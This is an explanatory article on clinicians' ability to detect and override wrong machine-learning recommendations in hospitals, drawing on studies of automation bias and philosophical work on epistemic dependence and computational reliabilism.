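# Clinicians' ability to override machine-learning recommendations

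## What overriding a recommendation requires

Hospitals use machine-learning systems to read scans, estimate risks, raise alerts and propose treatments. They assume that a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other health professional) can reject a wrong output. Having a person review a system's output before it takes effect is called keeping a human in the loop. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such a review, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

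In an invented case, a doctor covering four wards gets an alert at three in the morning, near the end of a long shift. The patient is a 74-year-old man with heart failure who is recovering from hip surgery. The hospital's software rates him at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends antibiotics and two liters of intravenous fluid. His pulse of 118 and high white cell count both fit an infection. But he takes a steroid, which raises the white cell count, and a nurse mentions that he missed his evening beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. His ankles are already swollen, and two liters of fluid could build up in his lungs, but if he does have sepsis, delaying treatment could kill him.

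A recommendation is any system output that suggests a clinical action, such as an alert, a risk estimate or a proposed treatment. An override is a clinician's decision to act differently from the recommendation. A clinician can override all or part of a recommendation, for instance by giving the recommended antibiotics but withholding most of the recommended fluid.

### What the system hands over

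The form an override takes depends on the kind of tool. Large language models (LLMs), the last kind below, are trained on text and answer questions in prose, as the model behind ChatGPT does.

| What the clinician receives | Example | What an override looks like |
|---|---|---|
| An image finding | A box around a possible nodule on a chest X-ray | The radiologist reports the spot as a blood vessel |
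| A risk score | A 31% chance of deterioration within 12 hours | The doctor leaves a high-scoring patient on the ward, or sends a low-scoring one to intensive care |
| An alert tied to a protocol | A sepsis alert that opens a standard set of orders | The doctor closes the set or deletes some of the orders |
| A proposed dose or treatment | An insulin dose, or a course of chemotherapy | The doctor prescribes something else |
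| An LLM's answer in prose | A paragraph on which antibiotic suits a patient with kidney disease | The doctor discards the answer, or one claim in it |

When a system recommends a dose, anyone can see whether the clinician departed from it. It is harder to tell whether a clinician has overridden a risk score, because the score doesn't specify an action and the clinician or hospital has to decide what to do about a 31% risk. An LLM's answer can mix right and wrong claims in one smoothly written paragraph. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, though none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

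The tools also undergo different amounts of outside scrutiny before they reach clinicians. According to BMJ Future Health, regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as medical device software; hospitals often build their own emergency-department risk scores without regulation, and the generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product that no medical regulator covers.

Most of these outputs come from the same basic procedure. The developers of a sepsis tool, for example, collect records from many past patients, each labeled with whether the patient turned out to have sepsis. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model uses a new patient's measurements to produce a probability of sepsis, and the software raises an alert if that probability passes a set threshold.

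Some clinically useful information is lost before a recommendation reaches the clinician. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of software that classifies bone marrow cells to help diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer. If the labels come from a majority vote among experts, the training data no longer show which cells the experts disagreed about. If the model then gives a new cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being something else, the software may display only "plasma cell." A patient could start chemotherapy partly because of that result. Showing the percentages may not help much, since modern neural networks tend to assign high probabilities to some wrong predictions.

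Older decision-support software applied written rules, and a clinician could trace the logic. Machine-learning systems work from statistical patterns that are often hard to interpret (Karraz and Shahin, 2026, *MDEF-AI*). The difficulty is greatest in general-purpose models such as LLMs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that information in these models is spread across billions or trillions of parameters, and that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. So the doctor may see that the man's risk is rated high without finding any reason she could argue with. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on a source for a belief whose grounds one cannot examine.

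### The four steps of an override

To override the fluid order, the doctor has to notice that something may be wrong, judge that it is wrong, act differently, and have her decision stand.

Errors are hardest to notice when the system is usually right. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes people as least likely to catch a generally reliable system's errors when they are juggling several tasks at the end of a shift, as the night doctor was. The article also warns that a model may make confident predictions about a kind of patient absent from its training data, so the screen looks the same for an unusual case as for an ordinary one. In the invented case, a nurse's remark about a missed tablet made the doctor doubt the recommendation.

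Clinicians have even less to prompt doubt when a system flags nothing. Karraz and Shahin imagine an X-ray system that detects 95% of lung nodules. A radiologist can examine and dispute any region the system marks as suspicious. But if it returns "no findings" for a patient whose nodule it missed, the radiologist may feel reassured and look less carefully. Karraz and Shahin present this effect as a hypothesis, based on a thought experiment, but no safeguard triggered by an alert will protect against it.

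The doctor then has to turn a doubt into a correct judgment. The pulse and the white cell count both have harmless possible explanations, but neither explanation rules out sepsis. Expertise helps less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Even the very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The scores do not distinguish readers who noticed nothing wrong from those who noticed a conflict but deferred to the suggestion.

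Clinicians can also wrongly reject a sound recommendation. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (2026) reviewed systems that propose cancer treatments to hospital teams. In some cases where the team and the system disagreed, the team had departed from established guidelines and the system had made no error. Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that the system is wrong, although departing from guidelines may suit a particular patient.

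Clinicians may accept a recommendation even when they distrust it. In the mostly nurse sample of *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The study was small and used written or simulated cases with no patient at risk, so the rate may not carry over to a ward. One possible explanation the paper gives is that accepting saves effort. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomized experiment consistent with this, in which 2,784 participants did a data-labeling task and corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting took extra work. If accepting the sepsis orders takes one click and declining them takes a written justification and a phone call, the software has made overriding the recommendation harder.

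Finally, the override has to take effect in time and remain in place. The doctor may cancel the fluid after a nurse has hung the bag, or a senior colleague may reinstate the order. A nurse who spots the problem first may have no power to cancel anything. Hospitals often record this stage with a signature. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (2026) treats the signature as weak evidence because it shows that a review took place, but not that the reviewer could have stopped the process.

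Failures at the four steps compound, so most wrong recommendations can reach the patient even when clinicians usually succeed at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that they succeed at each step 80% of the time. Out of 100 wrong recommendations, they notice a problem in 80, correctly judge 64 to be wrong, act against 51, and see their decision stand in 41. The other 59 still reach the patient.

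### Four outcomes and two rates

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow it or override it.

| | Clinician follows | Clinician overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Right recommendation** | The patient gets the benefit of good advice | The patient loses it |
| **Wrong recommendation** | The error reaches the patient | The clinician catches the error |

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians override. The false override rate is the share of right recommendations that they override. In symbols:

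catch rate = wrong recommendations overridden ÷ all wrong recommendations

false override rate = right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations

Neither the catch rate nor the false override rate means much alone. A clinician who dismisses every recommendation unread overrides all the wrong ones but also all the correct ones, so both rates are 100%. For a clinician who accepts every recommendation, both are zero. Clinicians who can tell good recommendations from bad have a catch rate well above their false override rate.

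The share of overrides that are mistaken also depends on how often the system errs. Suppose a system makes 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones, and clinicians override 90 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. They catch 60% of the errors and override only 10% of the right recommendations, yet 90 of their 150 overrides are mistakes. A safety officer who saw only that most overrides were mistaken might tell staff to override less, and they would then miss some of the 60 errors they had been catching.

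*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which dermatologists gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. When the dermatologist was right and the advice wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%). When the dermatologist was wrong and the advice right, he or she switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (about 10%). The dermatologists mostly kept their initial answers whether or not they were right, so the first figure alone would make their oversight of the AI look better than it was.

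*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice, explains that counts of final decisions cannot distinguish someone who examined the advice from someone whose opinion happened to agree or disagree with it. Recording people's answers before they see the advice can help show the difference. For example, a doctor who never gives heart-failure patients two liters of fluid would correctly override a recommendation to do so, but her override would be little evidence that she would catch a different error.

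Calculating either rate also requires knowing which recommendations were right. Researchers can fix the answer in advance in an experiment, but in practice it can stay in dispute. Gitau notes that experienced hematologists classify the same borderline cell differently, and that a myeloma diagnosis depends on such cells making up at least 10% of the marrow. Near that threshold, whether a clinician made a catch or a false override may depend on which expert grades the decision.

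### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." Automation bias leads to two kinds of error.

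Acting on a system's wrong advice is called an error of commission. *Black Box Warning* (2023) mentions a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

An error of omission occurs when a clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues (2017) measured the two kinds of error separately. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people working without software. Such errors are easily left out of the two rates above, because a missing alert leaves no output to follow or override. Karraz and Shahin argue that they are also left out of incident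 reports, because the record shows that a clinician missed a diagnosis but includes nothing about the system.

Following one wrong recommendation, an error of commission, does not establish automation bias. It can be sensible to follow a system that is nearly always right, even when it turns out to be wrong, if no visible evidence contradicted it. People also defer to human advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with AI estimates on screen. They used a stricter test of automation bias, counting only cases in which wrong AI advice replaced an expert's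 earlier correct estimate, and found a rate of about 7%.

Under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice, has received less study than over-reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 analysis of automation, which *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) cites, already discussed disuse alongside misuse. Under-reliance could be the worse error for a patient. If a doctor decides against antibiotics for a patient with sepsis, a correct recommendation to give them will not have helped.

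### What the clinician needs

In a commentary summarized in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* (2026), Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement amounts to oversight only if the clinician knows the system, has time to weigh its output, has the authority to contest it, and can step in in practice. European law has similar requirements for those who oversee high-risk systems.

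Knowledge and time matter mainly for noticing and judging. The night doctor could do both much better if she knew whether the sepsis model takes the drug chart into account. If it does not, it cannot allow for the steroid or the missed beta blocker. These may have caused the high white cell count and fast pulse, which could have raised the score just as an infection would. She also needs a few minutes at the bedside, but three other wards are waiting for her. Authority matters for acting otherwise. If a protocol lets only a senior doctor decline the sepsis orders, she cannot make that decision herself. Practical ability may depend on something as simple as a cancel button that works before the fluid starts running.

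The three authors want hospitals to build in these conditions at every stage, from a system's purchase to its retirement, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a related complaint from W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, that current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians to review each recommendation safely and effectively.

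A hospital cannot decide once, for all its staff and tools, whether clinicians have what they need to override a recommendation. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing what one reviewer has with what one specific checking task requires, since the same knowledge and time may be enough for one task and too little for another. The study drew on online discussions among health workers and did not observe a system in use, so the proposal remains untested. It fits the night doctor's case well enough. She could check a proposed insulin dose against the last glucose reading in a minute, yet have no good way to check the sepsis score with the same training and on the same shift.

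## Finding out what the clinician can check

People constantly rely on claims they cannot check, as the night doctor does with a sepsis score. The philosopher John Hardwig began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with examples of his own. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of its carburetor, and that his irregular heartbeat came from premature ventricular contractions, a type of extra beat. He had no evidence for any of this himself and took the word of people who did.

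Hardwig argued that a person can rationally believe a claim without having evidence for it, if she has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. For example, a patient who can't read a heart tracing may know that her cardiologist trained for years and has looked at hers. Even if she can't gather, judge or understand the evidence herself, she would do worse by making her own diagnosis.

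He required that any chain of vouching end with someone who has the evidence, a condition that matters a great deal for computers. B can rely on C, who vouches for A, and the chain can be longer, but vouching alone establishes nothing about the patient's heart.

Hardwig also described when a layperson may refuse to defer. She can reasonably doubt an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues, because she can notice those things without knowing the subject. She can also raise objections about the subject, but only the expert can judge whether they are any good. The night doctor is better placed than Hardwig's layperson because she knows medicine, but she doesn't know how the score was produced.

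*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects Hardwig's thesis that someone who believes a claim on another's word has no evidence for it. The dispute affects how the doctor should treat the score. If the system's good record is evidence that this man has sepsis, she can weigh it against the missed beta blocker. On Hardwig's view, the record shows only that the score is usually worth heeding. She still has to weigh the two, and his view gives her little help with that.

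### Dependence on computer systems

In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven applied the worry to computerized workplaces, where he saw "artificial authorities" replacing the personal authorities of traditional organizations. Users may come to depend on their tools so heavily that they can no longer think for themselves about what is right or account to others for what they did.

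Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, sets out the fuller argument that van den Hoven published in 1998. He called a workplace an epistemic niche if it meets four conditions:

- Nobody can monitor or keep track of everything the computers are doing.
- Staff have to decide, with very little time and no way to get expertise from outside.
- The software may contain errors, such as bugs, a flawed model of the world, or behavior that emerges only when systems connect to each other.
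- Staff therefore cannot question the system as they would question a human expert to find out whether to believe it.

A busy night shift can meet all four conditions. Van den Hoven described a person who depends on a system inside such a niche as "epistemically enslaved" to it and argued that she is not morally responsible for disasters that result from its errors.

Rooksby thinks this goes too far. She imagines an air traffic controller who sees a plane heading for a runway that the computer reports as clear. The controller can believe her own eyes and still act on the computer's report, because the computer is usually more reliable than she is. The software hasn't forced her to believe the report, though she may have no reasonable alternative to accepting it. The nurses described earlier, who trusted the wrong recommendations less but still accepted half of them, may have been doing something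 similar.

She also points out that people often have a choice about what to do with information they can't check. Van den Hoven had discussed a case in which French police officers shot and killed a driver because a computer wrongly listed his car as stolen. The officers had no way to know the listing was wrong, but it contained no instruction to shoot. Likewise, a doctor who can't check a risk score may still choose between moving the patient, repeating a blood test and coming back in an hour.

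### How an output becomes binding

Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, apply these ideas to life-critical care. They call the highly digitized workplaces in which clinicians now make decisions artificial epistemic niches. Dependence becomes harmful, in their account, when a clinician cannot critically assess an output on the spot and for that reason has a moral obligation to comply with it. As a series of premises, the argument goes like this:

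1. A clinician in an artificial epistemic niche receives a system's output about a life-critical decision.
2. She has good reason to think the system is reliable.
3. She cannot critically assess, there and then, whether this output is sound.
4. Failing to comply is a moral risk, and she cannot justify that risk then and there.
5. A clinician ought not to take a moral risk that she cannot justify.
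6. Therefore she has a moral obligation to comply.

The claims about the niche, the inability to assess the output, the unjustifiable risk and the obligation come from Pozzi and her co-authors. The premise about reliability comes from Hardwig's account of dependence. The rule against unjustifiable risks spells out an assumption that the inference needs.

If the argument is right, giving the night doctor a cancel button changes very little. She could press it, but she would be wrong to. Her hospital could truthfully report that a doctor reviews every sepsis order, even though she could never rightly refuse one.

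However, this argument treats refusal as the risky choice and overlooks the risk of complying, which is that two liters of fluid could harm a man with heart failure. If the doctor can't assess the score, she can't justify the fluid by its soundness, only by the system's record. She is therefore obliged to comply only if that record is good for patients like this one and the harm from wrongly refusing is at least comparable to the harm from wrongly complying.

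A clinician may also be able to tell whether an output is right without being able to see how the system produced it. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives the example of software that detects skin cancer in images. A physician cannot explain how the software reached its diagnosis, but can often interpret the result and in many cases verify it. In those cases the third premise is false, no matter how opaque the software is.

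In the remaining cases, the system has a good record with similar patients and the clinician has no other information to judge by. The argument for following the recommendation is then hard to reject, and following it may well be best for the patient. But the hospital can no longer count the clinician's review as protection against the system's errors.

### Laboratory tests and colleagues

Doctors depended on sources they couldn't inspect long before machine learning. Few could explain exactly how a laboratory analyzer measures potassium. Rooksby notes more generally that van den Hoven's definition would make her enslaved to her mechanic and her glasses. Durán and Jongsma observe that physicians use MRI scanners without fully understanding them, and remain responsible for how they use them.

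A doctor can check a laboratory result. If a potassium level comes back dangerously high in a patient who looks well and has a normal heart tracing, she can send a second sample, because she knows that blood cells sometimes burst in the tube and release potassium. Rerunning a sepsis model on the same record is not a comparable check, because it would normally return the same score.

A colleague can answer questions. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) notes that even a patient who can't follow the medicine can ask whether a physician's reasoning is consistent and what evidence supports it. Colleagues are also accountable. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) reports a widely held view that scientific collaboration requires trust as well as reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who can answer for their actions. On that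 view, a doctor can rely on a sepsis model but cannot trust it as she trusts a cardiologist.

Consulting a cardiologist and consulting the sepsis model also differ on Hardwig's condition about the end of the chain. If the night doctor phones a cardiologist who has read the man's heart tracing, the chain ends with someone who has evidence about this patient. The model's developers have evidence about how often it was right for past patients, but none of them has looked at the man on the ward.

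These differences are matters of degree. A colleague may be unreachable at night, and some laboratory results are hard to confirm. A prediction model could be as easy to check as a potassium level if its failures were well documented and a quick test could confirm its predictions.

### Whether a reliable record is enough

Durán and Jongsma argue that clinicians can be justified in trusting a system's results without understanding how it works, provided they have good grounds for thinking it reliable. They call this position computational reliabilism. Their example is an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is a reliable system, staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right. Four things can support a claim of reliability:

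- Developers have compared the system's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis suggests that the results reflect core features of the problem and are not a quirk of the model.
- The system has a history of successful use.
- Experts have evaluated it.

They are skeptical of demands for transparency as an alternative. A second program that shows how the first one works is opaque too, so the doctor would have to trust its account. Medicine has also long used treatments that nobody could explain. Funer cites London's argument that doctors prescribed aspirin for a long time with only a rudimentary idea of how it worked, and that this is still true of lithium.

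This is a good case for adopting a system. It is less helpful at the bedside, because reliability describes many results and the doctor is deciding about one. Suppose a sepsis tool gives the right recommendation for 900 of 1,000 patients. It is right about 860 of the 900 patients who do not take steroids, but only 40 of the 100 who do. The hospital can accurately describe the tool as 90% reliable, but the relevant figure for the night doctor's patient, who takes a steroid, is 40%.

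She could ask for the figure for patients like hers, but a narrower group contains fewer past patients. There may be no record of how the tool performs for 74-year-old men with heart failure who take steroids, have just had hip surgery and have missed a beta blocker.

Funer calls the distance between general statistics and a particular patient an "epistemic gap." All evidence-based medicine has this gap, since any patient may be a statistical outlier. Physicians narrow it by using their background knowledge to adjust a general finding for what is unusual about the patient. An opaque score makes that adjustment difficult because the doctor can't tell whether the score already accounts for the steroid. A doctor who lowers the risk estimate may therefore count the steroid twice, while one who leaves the score alone may ignore it.

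Durán and Jongsma accept some of this. They note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, differed between a New York cancer center and a Copenhagen hospital. They also deny that trusting a result is enough to justify acting on it. When software detects an increased risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one physician may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can accept the risk estimate and say they are putting safety first.

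The title of a published reply to them, *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know*, names a useful feature. If the sepsis tool flagged patients unlike those in its training data, the doctor would have some idea when its average no longer applied. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) are more critical, arguing in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes contexts, even though the systems are often very reliable.

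### The physician's authority

A physician also has to explain her decisions. Funer argues that medical expertise enables a doctor to give advice, but that she is entitled to give it because she can offer reasons that the patient could examine. His example is a patient deciding on a Covid-19 vaccine who has heard about rare, sometimes fatal side effects. Quoting the probabilities will satisfy some patients, but others want to know where the numbers come from and how they apply to their own case. A doctor relying on an opaque recommendation can tell them little about either.

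Funer thinks accuracy is often sufficient, and he doesn't conclude that every system must be transparent. He wants medicine to identify which decisions need more insight. But his point also applies to refusals. A doctor who can't reconstruct the reasons for a recommendation will find it hard to explain to a patient, or later to an inquiry, what was wrong with it.

Some writers go further and deny that medical AI should be treated as an epistemic authority, a source whose statements are in themselves a good reason for belief. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object to giving AI systems a standing similar to that of clinicians, whether or not clinicians are also expected to defer to them. Clinicians have to answer to patients for a course of treatment. They can also learn things from a patient's own account of an illness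 that don't fit the software's categories.

Another objection is that doctors look for causes, while machine learning finds accurate correlations, so AI should remain one of the doctor's tools. Doctors use lithium without knowing its mechanism, but this is consistent with the objection, because a randomized trial can show that a drug causes an improvement even if nobody knows how. It is harder to show this from a pattern in hospital records. If sicker patients tend to receive more fluid, the records will link fluid with death even if the fluid helped. The objection is therefore stronger against software that recommends treatments than against software that identifies what is on a scan.

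### Three questions for any output

Whether a clinician can check an output depends on the tool and on the ward. A hospital can find out by asking three questions about each output before staff start using it:

1. What evidence will the clinician have that does not come from the system?
2. How soon will that evidence arrive, and will it come before the action is hard to undo?
3. What finding would count as a sign that the output is wrong?

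Evidence is independent only if it could be right when the system is wrong. If the sepsis model used the man's pulse of 118, looking at that pulse again adds no independent evidence, but the nurse's remark about the missed tablet does, provided the model did not have that information.

Staff should answer the third question in advance and in writing, by completing the sentence "We would reject this output if…" If experienced clinicians can't complete it, their colleagues on a night shift probably can't either. The table applies the questions to three tools.

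| | A marked spot on a chest scan | A dose for a patient with sepsis | A risk of death within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent evidence** | The image itself and any earlier scans | Safe dose limits, an examination, the response to treatment | Errors in the record, facts the model lacks |
| **When it arrives** | At once, or after a further scan | At once for the limits, in minutes to hours for the response | At once for record errors, up to a year for the outcome |
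| **Sign of error** | The spot is part of a blood vessel | The dose is outside the limits, or the patient gets worse | A wrong diagnosis in the record; otherwise none for a single patient |
| **What a clinician can catch** | Many false findings | Dangerous doses, but few that are merely worse than another | Faulty inputs, but not a faulty estimate |

#### A visible finding

A radiologist can examine the same image the software analyzed. If the software marks a possible nodule on a CT scan, she can follow the spot through neighboring slices to see whether it continues as a blood vessel, and she can compare it with last year's scan. She can do this without knowing why the software marked the spot, and usually before anyone treats the patient.

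A radiologist can check the spots that software marks on a scan only if the findings are visible to a person. If software used the same scan to estimate the patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack, the radiologist would have no visible finding to inspect, and the estimate would be no easier to check than any other long-term risk score. Checking the marked spots also doesn't help the radiologist find a nodule that the software missed.

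#### A drug dose

The AI Clinician is a research system for treating sepsis patients in intensive care. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Every four hours, it recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Its developers trained it on past patients' records using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions tend to lead to a reward. The reward was survival at 90 days.

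A clinician can check some things about a recommended dose immediately. A pharmacist can set upper limits, and a nurse can notice a sudden jump from the previous dose. Blood pressure responds to a vasopressor within minutes, and urine output provides more evidence over the next few hours. If the pressure stays low or the lungs fill with fluid, the team can change the treatment before the next recommendation.

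None of this shows whether the dose was the best one. Blood pressure may rise on either of two doses even if only one improves the patient's chance of being alive in three months, and the team will never see what would have happened on the other dose. The problem is worst when a recommendation differs from usual practice, which is also where the system could be most useful. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. A doctor who sees an unusually low fluid dose can't tell from the dose whether it is a better treatment or a mistake.

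Checking also takes time. A recommendation every four hours is six a day for each patient, or 72 a day in a unit with 12 such patients. The team gains little from the system if it works out its own answer each time, but otherwise it has only the crude checks to rely on.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, used this system to ask who is accountable if an AI tool harms a patient. They argue that clinicians and safety engineers have less control over such systems' decisions and less understanding of how the systems reach them. In their analysis, nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for moral accountability, and they want assessments of accountability to include developers and safety engineers.

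A sign of error also has to stand out from the rest of the screen. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), one operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and tended to ignore them. She failed to notice when the machine was set to give an overdose. A warning about a dangerous fluid dose would be as easy to miss among dozens of trivial ones.

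#### A risk of future death

Suppose software estimates that a patient has a 40% chance of dying within a year, and the hospital uses such scores to decide whom to offer a conversation about end-of-life care. The doctor can check whether the record lists a cancer that the patient never had. She may also know something missing from the model's data, for example that he has just stopped eating. Beyond that, she has no way to tell whether the figure should be 40% or 20%.

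Waiting a year doesn't settle it either, because both figures are consistent with the patient living or dying. Checking the scores takes a group of patients, so a hospital's data team can do it but a doctor with one patient cannot. If the scores are accurate, about 40 of every 100 patients who score 40% should die within the year, though chance will usually produce anywhere from 30 to 50 deaths. If only 20 die, the scores were too high.

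Even the group figures can mislead. If doctors treat high-scoring patients less aggressively, some may die for that reason, and their deaths will make the scores look accurate. Other scores that predict a distant event, such as a patient's risk of opioid misuse, can have the same problem.

Of the three tools, this one comes closest to what Pozzi and her co-authors describe, because the clinician can do so little to assess the output on the spot. But a poor score doesn't automatically oblige the clinician to comply. Offering a conversation is a mild, reversible step, and the clinician can offer one to a low-scoring patient too. An obligation to comply would be far more troubling if the hospital used the same score to decide who gets an intensive care bed.

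### Making outputs easier to check

Van den Hoven argued that people who use information systems have a "meta-task responsibility," a duty to make sure that conditions allow them to do their job without causing harm. The night doctor would therefore have to make sure before her shift that she could check the sepsis score. Rooksby replies that an ordinary employee can't find bugs that the designers missed, and that junior staff would end up policing the information their superiors give them. Rooksby assigns the duty first to the organization, which can then delegate it to specific people and give them time and training to carry it out. Staff would still report oddities in the software, ideally through an anonymous channel.

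Her reply is convincing for the tools above, because clinicians can't get much of the missing evidence themselves. Only the hospital or the developer can find out how a sepsis model performs for patients on steroids, or compare a year of death-risk scores with actual deaths. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven also seek a remedy in the design of the niche.

Sometimes the hospital can change the recommended action so that the clinician sees its effects sooner. If the night doctor orders two liters of fluid at once, she may not learn that it was too much until the man struggles to breathe. She could instead order 250 milliliters at a time, checking his blood pressure and listening to his lungs before giving more. She still wouldn't know whether the sepsis score was right, but she would have seven chances to stop before he had received the full two liters.

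## Testing whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Clinicians who can check a recommendation may not do so. To measure how often they catch a system's errors, researchers show them a mix of correct recommendations and ones the researchers know to be wrong, then record their decisions. Most of these tests are vignette studies, in which clinicians decide on written or simulated cases, so no real patient is at risk.

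### Planting the errors

Researchers first need cases with known answers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, used the records of 45 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Several physicians had reviewed the charts to determine what was wrong with each patient. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, wrote five descriptions of people with depression and asked five specialists to rate 24 antidepressants for each.

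Experts sometimes disagree on the right answer, as with drug and fluid doses in sepsis. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, avoided this problem by planting doses so extreme that most clinicians would call them inappropriate. This makes the answers easy to grade, but it also makes the errors easier to catch than a dose that is slightly too high.

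The next choice is how many errors to plant. Jacobs and colleagues gave one wrong recommendation for every two right ones. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a test of software for trauma teams, gave each clinician nine right recommendations and three wrong ones about blood transfusion and neurosurgery. A tool in use may be wrong much less often, and clinicians who meet an error every few cases may become warier than they are at work. But testing a realistic error rate requires many more decisions. If a tool errs once in 50 recommendations, researchers need 5,000 decisions to collect 100 responses to errors, compared with 300 if it errs once in three.

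Researchers also randomly assign which clinicians see wrong advice and on which cases. Otherwise the wrong advice might fall on the hardest cases, and the researchers would blame it for mistakes caused by the cases' difficulty. Careful teams pre-register the test by publishing their main measure and planned analysis before collecting data. This stops them from measuring ten things and reporting only the one that came out best.

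### Choosing a comparison

Suppose 60% of doctors make the right decision after seeing a wrong recommendation. That figure means little unless we know how they would have done otherwise. If 70% decide correctly with no AI and 85% do so with correct advice, then the result with wrong advice is 25 percentage points lower than with correct advice, but only 10 points lower than with no AI. The other 15 points are the improvement that correct advice would have brought over no AI.

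| Compared with | What a gap shows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Wrong advice left clinicians worse off than working alone | Which clinicians noticed the errors |
| Error-free AI | Decisions depend on whether the advice is right | Whether clinicians would have done better with no AI at all |
| The clinician's own first answer | Who gave up a right answer for a wrong one | What the same clinician would have decided on seeing the advice first |

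Researchers can tell how advice changed a single decision only if they record the clinician's own answer before showing the advice. Rosbach and colleagues did this to get their figure of about 7% for pathology experts. However, people who have committed to an answer may defend it, and the method doesn't match how most tools work, since they show their output before the clinician has decided.

To calculate how often clinicians catch wrong advice, researchers have to record what clinicians did with each wrong recommendation. Average accuracy across a group isn't enough. If it falls by 10 points when the advice is wrong, clinicians didn't necessarily catch 90% of the errors, because some would have made the same decision whatever the advice was.

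### Wrong advice compared with no AI

Jacobs and colleagues tested 220 clinicians, nearly all of them psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants with and without recommendations from a simulated system. A choice scored 1 if specialists rated it best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor. The clinicians averaged 0.357 on their own, 0.384 with right recommendations and 0.299 with wrong ones. Only the drop with wrong recommendations was statistically significant. The system would have scored 0.667 by itself. The clinicians' confidence barely changed, even when wrong recommendations made their choices worse.

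These scores measure agreement with five specialists, all from the northeastern United States, and a psychiatrist trained elsewhere might reasonably choose another drug. This limitation affects the scores both with and without advice, so it doesn't explain the drop.

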